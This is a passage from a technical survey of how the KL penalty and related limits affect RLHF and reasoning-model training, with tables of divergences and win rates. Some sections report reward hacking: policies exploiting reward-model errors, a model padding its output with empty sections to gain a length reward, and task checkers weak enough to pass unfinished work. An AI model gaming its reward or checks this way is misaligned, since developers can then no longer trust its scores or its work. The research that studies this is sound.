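*Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* reports that the KL penalty proved unnecessary in a test that removed it. The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA with PPO and LoRA, which adjusted only about 0.2% of the parameters. They set β to 0.02 and had a pool of language models compare the responses with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, on 805 instructions.

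| Training | Win rate after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 37.0% |
| PPO with the ordinary KL penalty | 46.7% |
| PPO with negative KL estimates set to zero | 47.5% |
| PPO with no penalty | 48.2% |
| PPO with a Jensen–Shannon penalty | 49.8% |

The penalty clearly limited the divergence. By step 180, the policy without it had about six times the divergence of the policy with the ordinary penalty. On a separate task of writing short biographies, responses averaged 218 tokens without the penalty and 171 with it. The policy without the penalty had a slightly higher win rate, so the penalty did not improve the judged quality.

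The divergence still affected win rates, which were best across all the runs at about 0.05 to 0.12 nats per token, or 10 to 24 nats for a 200-token response. Win rates dropped significantly beyond that, and the researchers recommend stopping early. They also tried rewarding divergence instead of penalising it. Above about 0.16 nats per token, the reward levelled off or fell, and the square-root relation no longer held.

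They suggest that LoRA itself keeps the policy close to the reference because it leaves most parameters unchanged. They lacked the hardware to train the full model without a penalty, so this explanation is untested and their result may not hold for full fine-tuning.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments mostly test whether another method can replace the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tunes each method and compares win rates judged by a GPT model.

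| Model size | SFT only | RLHF with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 27.6% |
| 3 billion | 26.3% | 52.8% |

Without any regularisation, RLHF mostly gave only modest gains over SFT, and tuning the other settings did not make up for the missing penalty. Here the penalty affected the model's quality as well as its distance from the reference policy.

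The researchers got still better results by replacing the KL penalty with one on the size of the gradient. A large gradient means that a small change to the parameters would change the reward a lot. They argue that such sharp peaks in the reward often come from errors in the reward model, since true quality should not jump when a response barely changes. Their penalty steers training towards flatter regions, even if these are far from the reference policy. Their proof assumes continuous actions, whereas language models choose discrete tokens, so the evidence for the method is mainly experimental. The experiments suggest that RLHF needs some restraint, but that developers can restrain something other than distance from the reference.

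*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) gives another reason to doubt distance from the reference as a measure of safety. Its method estimates which responses resemble the reward model's training data and keeps the policy among those. With this method, the gold score kept improving at larger divergences than it did with a KL penalty at any coefficient tested. Evidently, a policy can leave the region where the reward model is reliable after a few nats in one direction but stay inside it after many nats in another.

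Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, instead fine-tuned the reward model to give lower scores to the responses that best-of-n sampling would pick, while still predicting the preferences in the data. This removes high scores that the data doesn't support. On Reddit summaries, best-of-n with the adjusted model won 39.2% of comparisons with human-written summaries, up from 32.0%.

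They then ran PPO on the same task with both reward models. The policy did much better with a KL penalty than without one when trained on the ordinary reward model, but with the pessimistic model it did better without the penalty and ended at a high divergence.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also argues, on theoretical grounds, that keeping a policy closer to its reference does not stop it from maximising a faulty reward. Developers of reasoning models have gone further. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe in which a program checks the answers, leaves out the KL term.

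### Why the results differ

Anthropic found that its KL penalty had a negligible effect, OpenAI found that InstructGPT needed one, and Gao and colleagues found that stopping early worked as well as a penalty. These results are compatible because the runs differed in length, reward scale, reward model and how the researchers chose a checkpoint.

Run length has the simplest effect. Suppose that c is 0.3 and that, without a penalty, √KL grows steadily to 10 (a KL of 100 nats) by the end of a run. At β = 0.001 the stopping point is a √KL of 150, and the run ends a fifteenth of the way there. At β = 0.02 the stopping point is 7.5, which the policy would reach three-quarters of the way through the run. If the run were half as long, √KL would reach only 5, and the policy would never reach the stopping point. Because the penalty slows the policy along the way, the policy would reach any stopping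 point slightly later than this estimate.

Training length may explain why two tests of removing the KL penalty at β = 0.02 had opposite results. InstructGPT's training used 256,000 responses. The LoRA runs used batches of 256, so after 100 steps they had used about 25,600 responses, a tenth as many. The LoRA runs may have been too short for removing the penalty to do much damage.

Reward scale can produce the same disagreement even in runs of equal length. With c at 0.3 and β at 0.02, the penalty stops the policy at 56 nats. If another team's reward model gives scores twice as large for the same responses, the stopping point rises to 225 nats, and a run that ends at 100 nats will show little effect from the penalty.

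With a poor reward model, true quality peaks at a smaller divergence, so the policy ought to stop sooner. But if the reward model's errors are easy to exploit, the score rises faster, which makes c larger and lets the policy move further before the penalty stops it. Huang and colleagues' two over-optimised summarisation runs would imply c values of 0.71 and 0.92 if the penalty had stopped them, about twice the value for the better-behaved summarisation policies. Unless developers raise β to compensate, the penalty is therefore loosest when the reward model is least reliable.

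Checkpoint selection can completely hide the effect of a penalty. Suppose an unpenalised policy improves up to 20 nats and then deteriorates until the run ends at 80, while a penalised one stops at 20. The penalty will look essential if a developer compares the final checkpoints, but will seem to have made no difference if they compare the best checkpoint from each run. Both results fit the single curve that Gao and colleagues found. Choosing the best checkpoint also requires a reliable way to recognise it. A judge that favours the same qualities as the reward model may keep scoring later checkpoints higher after other abilities have begun to decline, as Ivison and colleagues saw with AlpacaEval 2.

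## How far do reasoning models move with little or no penalty?

Developers of reasoning models often train with a very small KL penalty or none. Most use RLVR, in which a program checks the answer. Their models write thousands of tokens per response, compared with a few dozen for the early RLHF models. Two research groups have found that models trained this way choose most tokens much as their base models would. But over a long response, small differences per token can add up to a larger divergence than the early RLHF papers reported.

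### Why developers weakened the penalty

RLVR doesn't need the KL penalty to keep the reward reliable, because a program that compares a final answer with the known solution works just as well on responses that the reference policy would never generate.

DeepSeek made a related argument in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes the company's first widely used reasoning model. For mathematics, code and logic problems, DeepSeek used rules to reward correct answers. It avoided neural reward models for these problems because it had found that policies exploit them in large-scale training and that retraining them is expensive. In the final stage of training, it used reward models for helpfulness and safety, but included preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps because more could lead to reward hacking. According to Lambert, many reasoning recipes dropped the KL penalty to help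 the model learn, because verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation.

Checking programs can still be wrong. In *TMAX* (2026), Ivison, Yin and colleagues built about 14,600 command-line tasks for agents, each with a program to check the result. A later review by GPT-5.6 Sol flagged 76% of the tasks for checks too weak to establish that the agent had finished the job, and another 11% for giving away the answer. The researchers repaired most of the flagged tasks. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) describes a model that sometimes left its reasoning section empty and, once it was also rewarded for length, sometimes padded its output with extra empty sections.

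Dropping the penalty still risks losing abilities that the reward does not test. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* points out that the objective at β = 0 does not refer to the base model, so the policy can forget what the base model could do.

### DeepSeek-R1's changing reference

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, from its base model without SFT. It set the KL coefficient β to 0.001, the same as in Anthropic's early dialogue models, and trained for 10,400 steps. Every 400 steps it replaced the reference with the current policy, so the base model was the reference for only the first 400 steps. By the last 400, the reference had already been through 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

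If each of the 26 periods had reached its ideal solution, the whole run would have been equivalent to a single period at β = 0.00004. Probably none of them did, so this figure shows only the direction of the effect.

The penalty was also weak within each period. GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used, rescales rewards within each group of responses to the same question. If 8 of 16 responses are correct, training pushes tokens in correct responses up and tokens in incorrect responses down, each with a weight of 1. DeepSeek put the k3 estimator in the loss, so for a token that training has made more likely, the penalty's opposing pull can't exceed β, which was 0.001, or a thousandth of the push from the reward. If a token's probability has fallen a thousandfold and the policy still samples it, the pull is about 1. The penalty could therefore do little to stop the model from adopting new behaviors,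 though it offered some resistance to dropping old ones completely.

For R1 itself, DeepSeek began with SFT on several thousand examples of readable reasoning and kept the same coefficient and reference schedule in the first reinforcement learning stage. It also raised the clipping limit on each update from the usual 20% to 1,000% (ε = 10), so a token could become 11 times as likely before clipping took effect. Clipping didn't limit how much less likely a token could become, because the lower bound on the probability ratio was 1 − 10 = −9 and the ratio can't be negative. DeepSeek found that a lower ε cut off the gradient for many tokens and made the model worse, while a higher one could make training unstable.

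DeepSeek's account of R1's training gives the coefficient but not the divergence that either model reached.

### Training with no penalty

*UloRL* (2025), a method for training models on very long outputs, follows DAPO in removing the KL term. According to Lambert, GLM-5's developers removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement", and Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference policy.

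The default settings of training software don't reliably indicate which settings developers used. Lambert notes that the open-instruct library currently defaults to a β of 0.05, but Ivison and colleagues built TMax on that library and set β to 0.

Ivison and colleagues had first tried a small KL penalty. Training of their main model, which started from Qwen 3.5 9B, was unstable, and runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. The penalty made the collapse less severe, but the reward was lower overall than in runs without it. Because it changed the outcome, the penalty was binding by the definition used here. They report neither the coefficient nor the divergence for this test, so it doesn't show how much drift the penalty prevented.

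The way they chose the final model also made the penalty less useful. They tested a checkpoint every 100 steps and kept the best one, so a later collapse did not affect the released model. A team that kept the last checkpoint might have preferred the penalised run.

The unpenalised model did not get worse at the other tasks tested. Its score rose from 41.9% to 57.2% on Terminal-Bench Lite, a set of command-line tasks, and from 44.0% to 53.5% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. On AIME competition mathematics, with access to the same tools, it rose from 73.3% to 91.1%. These tasks resemble the training tasks in needing tools and careful reasoning, so they are a limited test of forgetting. Ivison and colleagues have published the model's training responses with their log-probabilities, so anyone could calculate the KL divergence by scoring those responses with the original Qwen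 model.

*ReToolSQL* (2026), one of two other projects that needed a penalty, trained Google's Gemma 4 E4B to write database queries. Without a penalty, the policy's entropy fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps, and accuracy then stopped improving. When the researchers applied a small penalty early in training and gradually reduced it, entropy fell more slowly and accuracy kept rising well past the point where it had stalled. The penalty helped by keeping the model trying different answers, even though the reward came from outside the model.

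In the visual-spatial reasoning project, training without a penalty easily collapsed, and a coefficient of only 0.0001 prevented this. The researchers suggest that the nature of the spatial problems may be the cause. Another possible explanation, if they used the k3 penalty that is usual in GRPO, is that this penalty acts much more strongly on tokens that have become far less likely. At β = 0.0001, its weight is negligible for tokens that have become more likely but reaches 1 for a token whose probability has fallen ten-thousandfold, so even a tiny coefficient could keep a policy from eliminating most of its alternatives.

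### How many tokens change

In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured where reinforcement learning changes a model's choices. They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained by RLVR. One used DAPO with no KL penalty, and the other came from SimpleRL, an open project that used GRPO.

The measurement had three steps:

1. The trained model answered each AIME problem 32 times.
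2. At every position in a response, both models gave their probabilities for the next token after the same preceding text.
3. The researchers calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which can range from 0 to 0.69 nats.

On the 2024 problems, the divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for the DAPO model and more than 98% for the SimpleRL model. On average, it was highest near the start of a response, fell in the middle and rose a little towards the end.

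The main results use only the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of 70%, because the models sampled from that set. This cutoff can hide changes. If the base model gives a token a probability of 75% and the trained model gives it 99%, that token is the only one left in both models after the cut. The measured divergence is then zero, although the KL divergence between the full distributions is at least 0.24 nats. Meng and colleagues repeated the calculation with estimates of the full distributions and again found that most positions hardly changed.

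The two runs differ in too many ways to attribute the gap between 83% and 98% to the KL penalty. DAPO allows larger increases in a token's probability at each update, selects questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time, and averages the loss differently. The two projects also used different training data. DAPO raised the model's accuracy on the 2024 problems far more, from about 8% to 45%, compared with 26% for SimpleRL. A larger improvement might involve changes to more tokens, with or without a penalty. *Sparse but Critical* does not list SimpleRL's KL coefficient.

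In a more controlled comparison, Meng and colleagues tested the effect of clipping by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B twice with DAPO, on the same data and with no KL penalty. Clipping stopped rewarding increases in a token's probability beyond 28% in one run and 20% in the other. The tighter limit left more positions nearly unchanged, but the positions that did change moved further. Clipping alone can therefore produce a gap in the same direction as the one between DAPO and SimpleRL, and it is unknown how much of that gap comes from the KL penalty.

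The 83% result by itself still shows that a model can stay close to its base at most positions without any KL penalty. The researchers saw similar patterns in Qwen3-8B, which they trained with DAPO for nearly twice as many steps as the 7B model, and in Mistral-Small-24B from SimpleRL.

Where the models differed, the trained model usually promoted a token that was already likely under the base model. At positions with a Jensen–Shannon divergence above 0.1, more than 80% of the DAPO model's top-ranked tokens were among the base model's top three. Only about 5% had a probability below 1% under the base model.

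### A method that moves further

This closeness to the base model depends on the training method. *Rebellious Student* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) applied the same measure to models trained with GRPO and with two self-distillation methods, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has extra information.

Their method, RLRT, reverses the usual direction of self-distillation. The program gives a correct solution to a copy of the model being trained, then compares the copy's probability for each token with the model's. When the model solves a problem, RLRT gives more credit to the tokens to which the copy assigned lower probabilities. The aim is to reinforce successful reasoning that the copy would not have predicted.

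Kim and colleagues measured the results on 30 hard prompts, which the base model had solved at most twice in eight attempts. Models trained with GRPO and with RLSD, the other self-distillation method, stayed close to the base at most positions. RLRT had far more positions with a divergence above 0.1. At those positions, RLRT and the base shared only about half of their 20 most likely tokens, and RLRT's top choice was over ten times as likely as the other methods' to be a token with a base probability below 0.1%. RLRT also scored higher, raising Qwen3-8B-Base's average accuracy on AIME 2024 from 10.4% to 27.9%, compared with 19.8% for GRPO.

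Kim and colleagues varied how training assigns credit to tokens but left GRPO's limits on updates unchanged. A model trained by reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward therefore does not have to stay near its base model, and in this comparison the method that moved the model further also did better.

Jensen–Shannon divergence understates the difference between the methods. Consider two positions, each with a choice between two tokens:

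| Change in the first token's probability | Jensen–Shannon divergence (nats) | KL from the base (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 80% | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| 0.1% to 50% | 0.21 | 2.8 |

The two changes have almost the same Jensen–Shannon divergence, but the second has more than three times the KL divergence. So a method that often promotes very unlikely tokens will have a much larger KL divergence than you would expect from its Jensen–Shannon figures.

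### From tokens to whole responses

The table shows the total KL divergence for three average per-token values at different response lengths. The highest value, 0.3 nats per token, is about the average for OpenAI's larger summarisation model at its maximum length. The last two lengths are the limits DeepSeek set for R1-Zero's responses before and after step 8,200.

| Response length (tokens) | At 0.001 nats per token | At 0.01 | At 0.3 |
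|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 300 |
| 8,000 | 8 | 80 | 2,400 |
| 32,768 | 33 | 328 | 9,830 |
| 65,536 | 66 | 655 | 19,661 |

A reasoning model that averages 0.001 nats per token would reach the summarisation model's 14 nats per response after 14,000 tokens. Per token, though, it would on average be much closer to its reference than the summarisation model is to its own.

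A model can have a large total KL divergence even if it is nearly unchanged at most positions. If 83% of positions each contribute 0.0001 nats and the other 17% each contribute 0.1, the average is 0.017 nats per token, or 137 nats over 8,000 tokens. If the split is 98% and 2%, the total is 17 nats. The per-position contributions are invented, because Meng and colleagues did not publish KL values.

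Another of their experiments gives a rough minimum for the KL divergence. They had the base model answer the AIME 2025 problems, but took the next token from the DAPO model wherever the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two exceeded 0.1. The DAPO model supplied an average of 326 tokens per response, about 9% of the total, and accuracy rose from about 5% to more than 33%, slightly above the DAPO model's own 32%. A Jensen–Shannon divergence above 0.1 means that the two models' probabilities for some set of tokens differ by at least 0.1/ln 2, or 14 percentage points. By Pinsker's inequality, the KL divergence at that position is then at least 0.042 nats. The combined model therefore diverged from the base by at least 326 × 0.042, or about 14 nats per response.

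This minimum applies to the restricted distributions that the models sampled from, and to a hybrid that followed the base model everywhere else. The DAPO model's actual KL divergence could be many times higher. But even this minimum of 14 nats is as much as OpenAI's larger summarisation model reached with a penalty.

In principle, a model could become more accurate with much less divergence. If the base model solves a problem with probability p, a policy that gives only the base model's correct responses, in the same proportions, has a divergence of −ln p, however long the responses are. That is 1.9 nats for a problem the base model solves 15.6% of the time and 6.9 nats for one it solves once in a thousand attempts. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, which requires an average divergence of only 0.96 nats. Its true divergence was probably far higher,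 since its responses also became much longer and it developed new behaviors such as reconsidering its work.

### Does the drift level off without a penalty?

In a lecture, Lambert plots the KL divergence logged while training the base version of OLMo-2-7B with GRPO at β = 0. Over about a million responses, the reward increased, while the KL from the base model first rose and then fluctuated. He describes this as a healthy shape. He doesn't state the KL values, but the training logs are public.

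In Gao and colleagues' penalty-free RLHF runs, by contrast, divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. One likely reason for the difference is that GRPO learns from differences in reward between responses to the same question, and a verifiable reward leaves no differences once every response is correct. A reward model can nearly always score some response slightly higher, so the policy keeps changing.

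A single run isn't enough to show that drift usually levels off, and in Meng and colleagues' 7B DAPO run, Jensen–Shannon divergence from the base model increased throughout training. It grew fastest at the token positions that had already changed most, while the majority stayed fairly stable.

### Limits on drift from the sampling policy

Developers who drop the KL penalty usually still limit how far the policy moves from the one that generated the current batch of responses. These two policies always differ slightly. The program that generates the responses often uses weights that are a few updates old, and small numerical differences between it and the program that calculates the gradients can give the same token different probabilities. If the gap becomes too large, the model learns from responses it would no longer generate, and training can collapse.

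This problem has become more serious as models have started to use tools. Ivison and colleagues saw instability increase after about 10 turns with the computer, but none in pilot runs with fewer than 5 turns. Calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision greatly reduced the mismatch between the two programs, and sampling 32 responses per task instead of 8 also helped.

They also replaced GRPO with an algorithm called DPPO. For each token in a response, it takes the difference between the probability at sampling and the probability under the current policy. If the difference is too large, with a threshold of 0.1 in TMax, the token is left out of the update. Ordinary clipping uses the ratio of the two probabilities instead, which gives different results for rare and common tokens:

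| Probability at sampling | Current probability | Ratio | Outside a 20% clipping range? | Difference | Masked by DPPO at 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 3 | Yes | 0.002 | No |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.83 | No | 0.15 | Yes |

The ratio overstates the change to the rare token, which hardly affects what the model writes, and understates the change to the common token, which noticeably alters the model's behaviour. Lambert reports that GLM-5 and Kimi use related methods that also drop tokens from the update when the sampling and training policies differ too much.

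These methods limit drift from the sampling policy, which is updated during training, so none of them ties the model to its reference. Suppose the base model gives a token a probability of 5%, and each round of training raises it by 10 percentage points before the updated model becomes the new sampling policy. Every round stays within DPPO's threshold. After nine rounds the probability is 95%, and that one choice contributes at least 2.6 nats to the divergence from the base model. A KL penalty with a fixed reference would have grown with each round, but drift from the sampling policy is measured from zero again after each update.

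The recipes differ mainly in how old a model they compare the policy with:

| Recipe | KL coefficient | Reference for the penalty | Limit on drift from the sampling policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first reinforcement learning stage | 0.001 | Replaced every 400 steps | Very loose clipping |
| DAPO | No penalty | None | Clipping, with more room for increases |
| GLM-5 | No penalty | None | Masking |
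| Kimi K2 to K3 | No penalty | None | Masking |
| TMax | 0 | None | Masking, with samples up to 4 steps old |

DeepSeek's changing reference falls between the two approaches. It tied the policy weakly to a model at most 400 steps old, while TMax limits the distance from a model at most a few steps old. Neither training objective measures the total distance from the base model.

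## How much of the distance from the base model comes from supervised fine-tuning?

Published KL figures for RLHF nearly always measure distance from the SFT model, so they exclude how far SFT moved the model from the base. Experiments that train the same model with SFT and with reinforcement learning suggest that the excluded distance is large. In one set of runs, SFT moved the model 12 to 32 times as far as reinforcement learning did. But most of these experiments began with models that had already been through SFT, and they applied the two methods separately to the same starting model, whereas developers apply reinforcement learning after SFT. There appears to be no published KL divergence between the base and SFT models for Tülu 3, OLMo 2 or Olmo 3, the families for which anyone could calculate it.

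### Why the stages cannot simply be added

For any single response, the log-ratio between the RL model and the base model splits into two parts:

ln(RL/base) = ln(RL/SFT) + ln(SFT/base).

Averaging over the RL model's responses gives

KL(RL‖base) = KL(RL‖SFT) + the average of ln(SFT/base) over the RL model's responses.

The last term resembles KL(SFT‖base), but it is averaged over the RL model's responses instead of the SFT model's. Reinforcement learning changes which responses the model writes, so it changes this term too.

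Suppose a base model refuses a certain kind of request 10% of the time, its SFT version 80% and its RL version 95%.

| Quantity | Nats |
|---|---|
| KL(SFT‖base) | 1.36 |
| KL(RL‖SFT) | 0.09 |
| Sum of the two, before rounding | 1.46 |
| Average of ln(SFT/base) over the RL model's responses | 1.90 |
| KL(RL‖base) | 1.99 |

SFT made refusals eight times more likely. The RL model refuses even more often, so the average of ln(SFT/base) rises from 1.36 nats on the SFT model's responses to 1.90 on the RL model's. Adding the KL divergence of 0.09 nats between the RL and SFT models, reinforcement learning increased the distance from the base model by 0.63 nats, nearly seven times the 0.09 that a training log would show.

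The average can also be negative. If reinforcement learning had brought refusals back down to 10%, the average would be −1.15 nats and would exactly cancel KL(RL‖SFT).

SFT's share of the total thus depends on how it is calculated. Comparing the distance before and after reinforcement learning attributes 1.36 of the 1.99 nats, or 68%, to SFT. Splitting the final distance by the formula attributes 1.90 nats, or 95%, to SFT. Both methods are legitimate, so a paper that reports a share should specify which one it used.

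### What limits the supervised stage?

The usual RLHF penalty includes only KL(RL‖SFT), so even a very strict penalty can only keep the policy at the SFT model, which in the example is already 1.36 nats from the base model.

SFT can also include a KL penalty. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) gives an objective that adds β × KL(π‖reference) to the ordinary SFT loss, with the model before fine-tuning as the reference. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with β from 0.03 to 1 and then ran GRPO on the resulting models. A stronger penalty kept the SFT model closer to its base. But it could also make the SFT updates less similar in direction to the later GRPO updates, so limiting how far SFT moves the model may leave more for reinforcement learning to change.

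Without a penalty, the training examples largely determine the distance. Lambert shows that the SFT loss equals KL(data‖policy) plus the entropy of the data, which training cannot change. Subtracting the SFT model's loss from the base model's loss on the same examples therefore gives

fall in loss = KL(data‖base) − KL(data‖SFT).

If the SFT model imitates the data closely, the last term is small, and the fall in loss is roughly KL(SFT‖base). A fall of 0.3 nats per token would mean a KL of about 90 nats over a 300-token response. The examples must be held out from training, because memorising training examples also lowers the loss on them. The estimate is approximate, but it needs only two loss values.

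### Equal accuracy at different distances

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared SFT and reinforcement learning on three language tasks and one robot task. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and trained OpenVLA 7B to pick up a can with a simulated robot arm. For SFT, the worked solutions came from DeepSeek-R1 in mathematics and from GPT-4o in chemistry. They used GRPO for reinforcement learning on the language tasks, with a reward for success and no KL penalty.

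They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best combinations of new and old abilities each method could reach. They tested the language models' old abilities on six benchmarks of common sense, factual knowledge, instruction following and coding. These scores hardly changed as reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task. SFT lowered them, most sharply when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with a large loss. SFT on the chemistry questions produced the same trade-off in larger Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

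In chemistry, reinforcement learning also reached a given accuracy at a much smaller KL divergence from the starting model than supervised fine-tuning did. Shenfeld and colleagues plot these divergences but don't state their values. They call the starting model, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, the "base", but it had already been through post-training. Their comparison therefore shows only how far each method moves an existing assistant and leaves out the assistant's distance from its pretrained model.

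To explain the difference, they built a much smaller task on which they could train networks to completion hundreds of times. A simple network receives an image of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity, so for a picture of a 4, "0" and "8" are both correct. Many policies are therefore perfectly accurate. Suppose the starting network gives each even digit a probability of 18% and each odd digit 2%. The next table compares three perfectly accurate policies for an even digit.

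| Answers after training | KL from the starting network (nats) |
|---|---|
| Any even digit, 20% each | 0.11 |
| 0 or 4, 50% each | 1.02 |
| Always 0 | 1.71 |

SFT on labels from either the second or the third policy moved the network further than necessary. Reinforcement learning rewards all even digits equally, so it tends to stay near the first policy. SFT on labels calculated to be as close as possible to the starting network caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on the answers of a network trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's results. The distribution the network learned therefore mattered more than the algorithm.

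### How well does KL predict forgetting?

In the digit task, the researchers measured forgetting as the network's loss of accuracy on pictures of clothing, which it had learned to classify earlier. A single quadratic function of the KL divergence fit the forgetting from both SFT and reinforcement learning, with an R² of 0.96. Lambert's lecture quotes this figure, but it applies only to the digit network, and the R² for the language models was 0.71.

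These results use KL(π₀‖π), where π₀ is the starting model, whereas the RLHF penalty uses KL(π‖π₀). The choice made little difference in the digit task, where KL(π‖π₀) predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.93. Changes in the network's weights were much poorer predictors, with R² values of 0.34 to 0.58. The researchers also prove that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the fully successful policy with the smallest KL(π‖π₀). The proof therefore uses the opposite order from the forgetting result, and it assumes a family of policies with a geometry that neural networks don't generally have.

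### The test that credits on-policy data

Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in two ways that could explain its smaller divergence. The model learns from its own current responses (on-policy data), and it learns to avoid wrong responses as well as repeat right ones. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task to separate the effects of these two differences.

| Method | Source of the responses | Uses wrong responses? | KL at a given accuracy |
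|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The model being trained | Yes | Smaller |
| 1–0 Reinforce | The model being trained | No | Smaller |
| SimPO | Other models | Yes | Larger |
| SFT | Another model | No | Larger |

The divergence depended heavily on the source of the responses and little on whether the model learned from wrong ones. 1–0 Reinforce amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers, resampled during training, so imitation alone does not cause a large divergence.

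The source of the training answers can greatly affect the divergence. A model that already answers a question correctly half the time can reach full accuracy on it by dropping its wrong answers, which produces a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If it learns instead from another model whose wording differs by 0.1 nats per token, a 200-token answer contributes 20 nats, most of it unrelated to correctness.

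### Measured divergences for SFT and GRPO

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) give numbers where *RL's Razor* gives only plots. They trained instruct models on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. In SFT, the models imitated correct responses from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In a variant called Self-SFT, they imitated their own correct responses, generated before training began.

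The next table gives KL(π₀‖π), estimated from 100 examples per task, for the two smallest models. The values are so large that they must be sums over whole responses. The numbers in brackets are the average fall in accuracy on other tasks, in percentage points, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Model and method | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, SFT | 61.1 (26.2) | 48.4 (28.9) | 1,254.7 (24.2) |
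| Llama-3.2-1B, Self-SFT | 52.4 (6.9) | 39.3 (34.6) | 796.7 (25.3) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO | 2.6 (1.6) | 4.1 (0.3) | 70.6 (−0.6) |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, SFT | 47.8 (6.2) | 9.2 (11.9) | 846.6 (29.5) |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Self-SFT | 25.0 (3.0) | 3.0 (14.0) | 896.1 (19.5) |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 1.5 (0.6) | 0.4 (0.5) | 34.9 (0.9) |

SFT produced 12 to 32 times the divergence of GRPO, though part of that gap may come from the training settings. The learning rate for these two models was 0.0001, ten times the rate that Zhang and colleagues used for SFT on mathematics. A lower rate reduced forgetting under Self-SFT, but the models then failed to reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more training. GRPO also had a KL penalty (β = 0.05), while SFT had none. The runs did not all end at the same accuracy, so the table does not compare the methods at equal performance the way *RL's Razor* does.

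The KL penalty is probably not why GRPO forgot so little. When Chen and colleagues removed it, the balance between abilities gained and lost stayed about the same, except for the Llama models on IFEval. They don't list the divergences for the runs without it, so we don't know how much the penalty affected the distance from the base model.

They also doubt that KL explains forgetting as fully as Shenfeld and colleagues suggest. Across all their runs, the correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52. Qwen lost 14 points on other tasks after moving 3.0 nats in Self-SFT on MMLU, while Llama lost nothing after moving 70.6 nats in GRPO on Countdown. Response length could account for some of this, since KL is summed over the whole response and the change per token can be very different in a long calculation and a short answer.

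### Measurements that start from a base model

*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026), a paper on teaching models to admit ignorance, contains a rare measurement of the distance from a pretrained model to its SFT version. It reports the per-token KL(base‖SFT) between the pretrained Llama 3.2-3B and a version fine-tuned on short questions and answers, measured over question–answer pairs from each dataset.

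| Dataset | Subject | KL(base‖SFT) per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | General knowledge | 3.54 |
| MedQA | Medicine | 3.06 |
| SciQ | Science | 5.14 |
| Mean | | 3.91 |

The mean is about ten times the per-token divergence of OpenAI's RLHF summarisation models, but it is calculated with the two models in the opposite order, which can greatly inflate it. Suppose the base model gives the right next token a probability of 5%, and SFT raises that probability while keeping the other tokens in the same proportions to one another.

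| Probability after SFT | KL(base‖SFT) | KL(SFT‖base) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| 99.9% | 6.4 | 3.0 |

A barely noticeable gain in confidence adds 2.2 nats of KL divergence in the order the paper used and 0.1 in the usual order. Short factual answers are also an extreme case, because SFT teaches the model to give one specific answer and stop, whereas a base model might continue in many ways. A general assistant's SFT data would probably produce a smaller change per token over much longer responses.

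The same paper tested a method that gives less weight to facts outside the base model's knowledge. The mean divergence fell to 3.69, although the divergence on SciQ rose slightly. This is consistent with SFT moving a model less when the examples resemble what it would already write, but the lower weights also mean less training overall.

*Sparse but Critical* compares SFT with reinforcement learning using DAPO, both starting from Qwen2.5-32B. Far more positions had a high Jensen–Shannon divergence from the base model after SFT than after DAPO, and SFT raised the divergence throughout the response. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) finds that in Olmo and Qwen models trained with reinforcement learning, KL per token is largest in the opening of a response and then drops sharply. If SFT changes every part of a response and reinforcement learning changes mainly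 the opening, the gap between their total divergences will widen as responses get longer.

### Open families with every checkpoint

None of these experiments measures both stages of a standard pipeline. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with SFT, then continued with a version of GRPO without a KL penalty. The final model had a larger KL divergence from the starting model than the SFT model did, so reinforcement learning added to the distance. But the final model kept more of the starting model's abilities, which is further evidence against a simple link between KL and forgetting. The paper reports no KL values, so the size of each stage's contribution is unknown, and the experiment again started from an instruct model.

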